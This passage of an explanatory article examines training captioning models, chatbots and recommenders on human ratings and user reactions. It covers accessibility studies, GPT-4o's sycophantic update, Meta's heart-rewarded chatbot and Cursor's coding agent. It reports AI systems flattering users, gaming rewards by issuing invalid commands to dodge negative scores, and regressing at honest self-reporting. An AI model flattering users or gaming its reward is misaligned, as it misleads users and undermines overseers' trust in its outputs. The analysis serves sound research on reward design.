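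MacLeod and colleagues then tested different disclaimers online with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Some participants read how likely each caption was to be right, and others read how likely it was to be wrong. For four captions that were at least partly wrong and fitted their tweets badly, the warnings about error lowered average trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, and the score for how much the caption helped people understand the picture from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. These effects are small, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four answers as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

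The warnings worked only when the tweet gave readers a reason to doubt the caption. For four captions that fitted their tweets well, the same warnings raised the score for understanding the picture from 3.8 to 4.0. One of those captions called two otters a bear, and another called pasta with pesto and basil food with broccoli. Believable mistakes like these can harm a blind reader more than absurd ones, but a sighted volunteer would probably vote no to both.

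Levinboim and colleagues cite this study as a reason to hide doubtful captions instead of adding disclaimers. How many to hide depends on the reader. One of the six Twitter users wanted less but reliable information, while another wanted more, even if some of it was wrong. A single average rating can't reflect both preferences.

### One picture in two articles

The best description also depends on why the picture is used. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) give the example of a picture of a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. A detailed description of the gazebo suits the Wikipedia article on gazebos but is little help in the article on sculpture.

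Kreiss and colleagues placed 18 images in 17 Wikipedia articles, with each image in three different articles, and asked sighted people to write descriptions for readers who couldn't see them. Sixteen blind or low-vision people then rated 68 of the descriptions, with four ratings for each, and 59 sighted people also rated descriptions. A description's relevance to the article (a regression coefficient of 0.44) and how well it helped raters imagine the picture (0.42) predicted the blind and low-vision raters' overall scores about equally well.

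Google's volunteers saw no article, so their votes could not measure this kind of relevance. Better votes alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the captioning model also received only the picture and would have written the same caption for both articles.

The study also measured how closely sighted ratings match blind ones. Kreiss and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 for overall quality and above 0.6 for relevance. If the relationship is linear, descriptions that sighted people rate one standard deviation higher will be about half a standard deviation better for blind readers. The two groups' underlying opinions may be closer than this, because averages of a few ratings are noisy. If each group's average had a reliability of 0.7, for example, the correlation without noise would be

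$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.7}} \approx 0.71$$

The sighted participants rated each description twice, before and after seeing the picture, and their agreement with the blind raters was almost the same both times. This is evidence that seeing the picture doesn't distort a rater's judgement. But the participants could see their first answers when they gave their second, so they may have just kept them. The descriptions were also written by people trying to help blind readers, whereas Google's volunteers rated machine-written captions with many mistakes.

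Blind raters, unlike sighted raters, tended to prefer longer descriptions. Length alone explained about 15% of the variation in the blind raters' scores. Sighted raters may therefore undervalue detail that blind readers want.

Rewarding length directly would be a poor remedy, as the audio captioning system that padded its captions showed. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) separated the effect of length from that of information. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to lengthen human captions, either by padding them or by adding details from other people's captions of the same picture. Thirty people who saw the pictures preferred captions with added details to padded ones of the same length. Blind readers may likewise prefer longer captions because they contain more information, although this experiment did not test blind readers.

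Automatic metrics can be worse guides to blind readers' judgements than sighted people are. In the study by Kreiss and colleagues, CLIPScore, which uses a pretrained model to measure how well a text matches an image, correlated at only 0.08 with the blind raters' overall scores. Including the article in the calculation raised the correlation to 0.20. CIDEr and similar formulas reward similarity to captions by sighted writers. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) warns that such metrics may undervalue descriptions that blind readers find more useful.

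Some researchers are trying to build metrics from blind people's own judgements. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) used the results of a user study to create training data for a new metric. The participants did not consistently prefer descriptions from GPT-4o, although the model is generally strong.

### Can sighted feedback still help blind readers?

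The 2019 study provides good evidence that training on volunteers' ratings can make captions more useful to people who cannot see the image. In the side-by-side test by Sharma and colleagues, OffPG, the model trained on real ratings, gained most on this measure. This is encouraging because a model trained to score well with volunteers could have learned to write safe, empty captions like "Person in a sport event".

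But the professional raters could see the pictures and had to guess what would help someone who couldn't. For one photograph, the starting model wrote "person in the water taxi" and OffPG wrote "athlete in action in the water". The raters gave OffPG's caption the highest possible score for informativeness. That caption is surely more useful than one with a serious mistake, but a blind reader still wouldn't know which sport it was. The test measured improvement over the starting model, and a caption can improve a lot without becoming good enough to rely on.

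In *Sightation Counts*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used sighted feedback more deliberately and asked blind people to judge the result. Two large models wrote descriptions of school science diagrams, guided by questions and answers about each diagram. Thirty sighted people then assessed 3,992 descriptions of 998 diagrams. They rated how factual, informative, concise and varied each description was, chose between paired descriptions, and picked the most valuable sentence in each.

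The team turned these assessments into about 16,000 pairs of better and worse descriptions. For about 10,000 of them, they made the worse version by deleting the most valuable sentence and the better version by deleting a different one. Because both versions lost a sentence, a model could not learn simply to prefer the longer text. They then trained a two-billion-parameter model on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation. Blind and low-vision teachers rated its descriptions an average of 1.67 standard deviations more useful.

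This is more direct evidence than the 2019 study offers, since the people who judged usefulness were blind or had low vision. It also suggests dividing the work so that sighted people check facts against the picture and blind people judge whether the text is useful. However, the team had first trained the model to imitate the larger models' descriptions, so the sighted feedback may not account for the whole gain. School diagrams also have a clearer purpose than ordinary photographs, which makes it easier to decide what a description should include.

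### Two scores instead of one

Another way to make ratings more informative is to score mistakes and omissions separately. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for this called THumB. Raters score each caption from 1 to 5 on precision (how accurate it is) and recall (how much of the important content it covers). The total is the average of the two, minus small penalties for poor language, wordiness or inappropriate comments about people.

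One of their pictures shows a broken fire hydrant whose spray creates a rainbow. A machine-written caption, "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street", scored 5 for precision but 3 for recall because it left out the rainbow. A human caption that mentioned the rainbow scored 5 for both. The machine's caption had the higher CIDEr score, 205.2 against 120.5.

The same reversal appeared across 500 MSCOCO images, each with one human caption and one from each of four models:

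| Source of captions | Precision | Recall | THumB total | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

People led on both THumB scores, with a larger lead on recall, while CIDEr placed them below three of the four models.

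Separate precision and recall scores also make it possible to choose the better caption for a particular use. For a picture of an otter with two frisbees, one model described a dog with a frisbee (precision 3, recall 4) and another described a small animal with three frisbees (precision 4, recall 3). Both captions have an overall score of 3.5. The second is better for an application where accuracy matters more, and the first is better where coverage matters more.

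Blind readers' difficulty in detecting mistakes might seem a reason to give precision much more weight, but that has a cost. Kasai and colleagues give "there is something on something" a precision of 5 and a recall of 1. They give a caption that mistakes the otter for a dog but describes the beach and both frisbees a precision of 3 and a recall of 5. If precision has weight $w$ and recall has weight $1-w$, the scores are

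$$5w + (1-w) = 1+4w \quad\text{and}\quad 3w + 5(1-w) = 5-2w$$

They are equal at $w = 2/3$. Once precision counts more than twice as much as recall, the useless caption wins.

THumB makes this choice visible, but it still relies on sighted people to decide what is important in a picture. Kasai and three of his co-authors did all the scoring, and none of them had low vision. They also saw the pictures without surrounding text, so a recall score of 5 does not mean a caption would suit both the gazebo article and the sculpture article.

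The human lead in recall has probably disappeared since 2021. Kapur and colleagues measured how well a description distinguishes its picture from 4,999 others by ranking the pictures with CLIPScore. The correct picture had an average rank of 26.8 with a human MSCOCO caption and 7.9 with a description by GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is best. The model's descriptions were much longer, but asking the model to be as concise as possible made them slightly more specific.

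This test measures how distinctive a description is, which is not quite the same as how well it covers what matters, and it does not reliably catch mistakes. In recent captioning studies that score correctness and coverage separately, such as the one by Tang and colleagues, the two still conflict.

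## What happened when products were trained on their users' reactions?

Google's volunteers rated captions meant for other people, but chatbot users who click a thumb or a heart are rating replies written for them, so nobody has to guess what the reader likes. Companies that trained their products on these reactions mostly got more positive reactions, but the products did not always get better. One ChatGPT update did well in its live test but was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. At Meta, a chatbot trained to get hearts began ending conversations for no reason.

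### The ChatGPT update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

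OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These votes are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that several changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

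Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of $w$, the flattering answer gets the higher total reward when $0.5w > 0.2$, or $w > 0.4$. Raising $w$ above 0.4 can therefore make the model favour flattery even if neither signal changes.

OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned votes into a reward. The answers a model writes during training have no votes, so the company presumably used another model to predict the votes. Wang and colleagues describe how such predictors can learn to give higher scores to answers that match the user's views, which puts an accurate answer at a disadvantage when the user is wrong.

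The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and in an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users liked it. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because its measures included thumbs votes, which a model could have learned to win by flattery.

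Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. But users in the A/B test had preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day, and those results outweighed the team's objection. OpenAI's teams later concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

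In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may not be enough, because the flattering version had also drawn more people back each day. The rollback was also only a partial fix. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

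OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It has since blocked at least one release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled in September 2026. The model had become worse at reporting its own actions honestly and at asking for permission, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*.

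The conflict between what users like and what is good for them continued after the incident. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A year later, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that people were still campaigning for GPT-4o's return.

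### Hearts as one reward among three

Meta tested a similar reward under more controlled conditions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up votes. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay, since satisfied users may be more likely both to give hearts and to keep using the chatbot.

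The team trained a model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the team had not directly trained any of the ten to earn hearts. The SPICE caption metric had also matched human judgements well until researchers trained a model to score well on it.

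Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. They rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) and varied only the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The hearts came from real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The helpfulness score came from a separate model trained on expert annotators' choices. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both heart-trained versions. A gain of 28% means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10.

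People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight began saying goodbye repeatedly and without reason. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The goodbyes were the most visible fault, but they can explain only a little of the 28% gain in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such messages by 2.1 percentage points raises the total by about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone the team noticed. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and companionship. Unlike the caption predictor that rewarded empty text, this predictor correctly predicted that people would like the new replies, but heart counts don't measure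 whether the replies did them any good.

### Why another Meta team used reactions only for ranking

A second team at Meta had similar signals and decided not to optimise them directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs, hearts and whether a person would write again within ten minutes. It found four problems with these predictors:

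- Delayed feedback: users rarely reward a clarifying question but do reward the final answer, so the thumbs predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Endings: users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- Uneven ratios: the balance of positive and negative reactions differs between tasks such as romantic role play and image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognising the task instead of judging the reply.
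- Earlier mood: the predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

A preference for long answers or flattery is probably more dangerous in training than the effects of the task and the user's earlier mood, because it directly changes which reply scores highest. If training compares several replies to the same message, the task and earlier mood are the same for all of them and largely cancel out, though they still make the predictor less informative about the reply itself.

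Nie and colleagues therefore used only two of the predictors, for thumbs-up votes and continued conversation, and only to help rank replies. A model writes several replies, the reward models rank them, and the next version learns to imitate the top reply if its score is high enough. This limits the damage a bad predictor can do, as does using the caption predictor as a filter.

Version 12 also made the team cautious. A reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But in the live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testing, version 12 had scored higher in only 43.7% of comparisons, which the team later recognised as a warning. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation. This reward model seems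 to have learned from annotators' choices, not users' reactions, so version 12 is better evidence against optimising too hard for any predictor's scores than against training on thumbs and hearts in particular.

The project also shows that stored judgements of a chatbot can go out of date quickly. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of that month's choices, but only 56 to 58% of those from the next three rounds, where guessing would match 50%. In a separate live test, active users engaged 10.6% more with a model trained on conversations with the newest version of the chatbot than with one trained on conversations with older versions.

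Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement. Since engagement was also the goal, these results can't show whether people benefited from the extra time they spent with the characters.

### Real reactions without a predictor

A company can avoid the predictor's errors by training only on outputs that already have a real reaction, as OffPG did with captions. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose apps have 400 million daily users, did this for its recommendations. The reaction in the OneRec Team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) is the time a viewer spent on a video. Long videos would have an unfair advantage, so the team compares each viewing with the same person's earlier viewings of videos of similar length:

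$$q = \frac{\text{earlier viewings that were no longer than this one}}{\text{all earlier viewings in the same length group}}$$

If a viewer watched a video for at least as long as 18 of 20 similar ones, $q$ is 0.9. The top quarter of viewings in each training batch get a reward of +1, videos the viewer marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

Many of the logged videos came from an older recommender whose probabilities the team could not recover. It gives the liked ones a weight of 1. An unweighted push against the disliked ones could make training unstable, so the team reduces it. The new model names each video with three codes, and for a code with a current probability $p$ below one half, the weight on a dislike is

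$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.004$ this is also about 0.004, so the push weakens as the code becomes rare. OffPG's push against a bad caption weakens in much the same way.

The team compared this reward with a reward model in live tests. The table shows changes relative to the previous recommender.

| App and measure | Reward model | Real viewing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% |
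| Kuaishou: watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% |
| Kuaishou: comments | +15.472% | +0.944% |
| Kuaishou Lite: time in app | +0.163% | +0.213% |
| Kuaishou Lite: watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% |
| Kuaishou Lite: comments | +11.284% | +3.958% |

Compared with training on the reward model, training on real behaviour led to more time in the app, which the team considers the most important measure, and more watch time in the main app. It led to less watch time in the Lite app and fewer comments, likes and shares in both apps. This is partly because the reward model combined several goals, while the reward based on real behaviour depended mainly on viewing time.

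The lead on time in the app may also be due to chance. In another live test, the same real-behaviour setup raised time in the app by 0.227% in the main app and 0.353% in Lite. These figures differ from those in the table by more than the real-behaviour reward's lead over the reward model. The lead on watch time in the main app is more convincing, since watch time rose by 0.648% in the other test. The report shows that real reactions can train a recommender about as well as a reward model, without the need to generate and score new recommendations.

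Fresh data helped here too. Comments in the main app rose by 6.4% when the training data included the new model's own recommendations, but fell by 5.0% when about the same amount of data came only from the older recommender.

### The gap between a reaction and a benefit

Let $u$ be the real benefit of an output to the user, $r$ the user's reaction and $\tilde r$ the predicted reaction, all on the same scale. The total error of a predicted reward is then

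$$\tilde r - u = (\tilde r - r) + (r - u)$$

Training on real reactions removes the predictor's error, but the gap between users' reactions to an answer and its benefit remains, however many reactions a company collects. If a flattering answer has a benefit of 0.2 and a typical reaction of 0.8, even a perfect record of reactions would still overstate its benefit by 0.6.

Kuaishou's results may show such a gap. When the new recommender handled all requests in a test group, views of videos new to the platform fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Lite. The recommendations also became more concentrated. The reward had no term for new videos or variety, but it may not be the only cause, because the whole system had changed. The tests also didn't measure whether viewers were glad to have spent more time watching.

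The gap is probably smaller when users can check the result. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its code-completion model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. An accepted suggestion can still contain a bug, but a programmer is more likely to notice bad code than a lonely user is to notice unhelpful flattery.

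Even with real reactions, the rules that turn them into rewards can go wrong. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains a coding agent on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages and kept slightly more of the agent's edits. But the team at first discarded examples containing invalid commands. A failed task could receive a negative reward, while a discarded one received none, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures. OffPG's formula has the same weakness as Cursor's original rule, because it treats an unrated nonsense caption as better than a caption with a low rating.

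### Votes from a public leaderboard

Caption-Quality began as an evaluation and became training data. The same can happen with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. AI companies closely watch the ranking determined by these votes, and they can also obtain some of the conversations.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this data helps. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the Arena.

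| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues infer that the model adapted to the leaderboard without becoming generally better. The evidence is suggestive, but MMLU measures something quite different from conversation, so a slightly lower score doesn't rule out better answers elsewhere. GPT-4o, not people, judged the wins. The model also learned from samples of Arena conversations, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the votes from that of seeing typical prompts. Seeing the prompts alone could help a good deal, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

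A company can also exploit a leaderboard without training on it. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that the Arena let some companies publish only their best result. If 27 models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the models' true score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but this bias follows from simple statistics.

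### How far the comparison with captions goes

The amount of optimisation matters in both settings. OnPG collapsed only when its predicted ratings had a large weight, and Meta's chatbot lost four times as much helpfulness when the weight on hearts tripled. Tests are most useful when they measure something other than the reward. Seo and colleagues had new judges answer new questions about OffPG's captions, whereas OpenAI's tests relied partly on the same kind of votes it had used in training.

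Products can have far more users than a rating project has raters, but they don't always get more feedback on each item. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, far more than the number of people who could have rated captions. But Google asked volunteers about every caption in the dataset, and each caption got eight to ten votes. At Meta, 999 messages in 1,000 got no heart, which may mean that the user disliked the message, was indifferent or didn't bother to react. Users who do react may be responding to something other than the text. eBay's shoppers, for example, may have rated the product rather than its translated title.

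The most important difference between a caption and a chatbot's reply is that the reply may be about the user's own ideas, plans or feelings, so training can raise the rating by pleasing the user without improving the answer. A caption describes a picture the volunteer can see and contains no opinion of the volunteer. Users of a live product also keep talking to the model their reactions helped shape, so each new version influences the next round of feedback. The caption ratings were fixed before training began, so the new model could not influence them.
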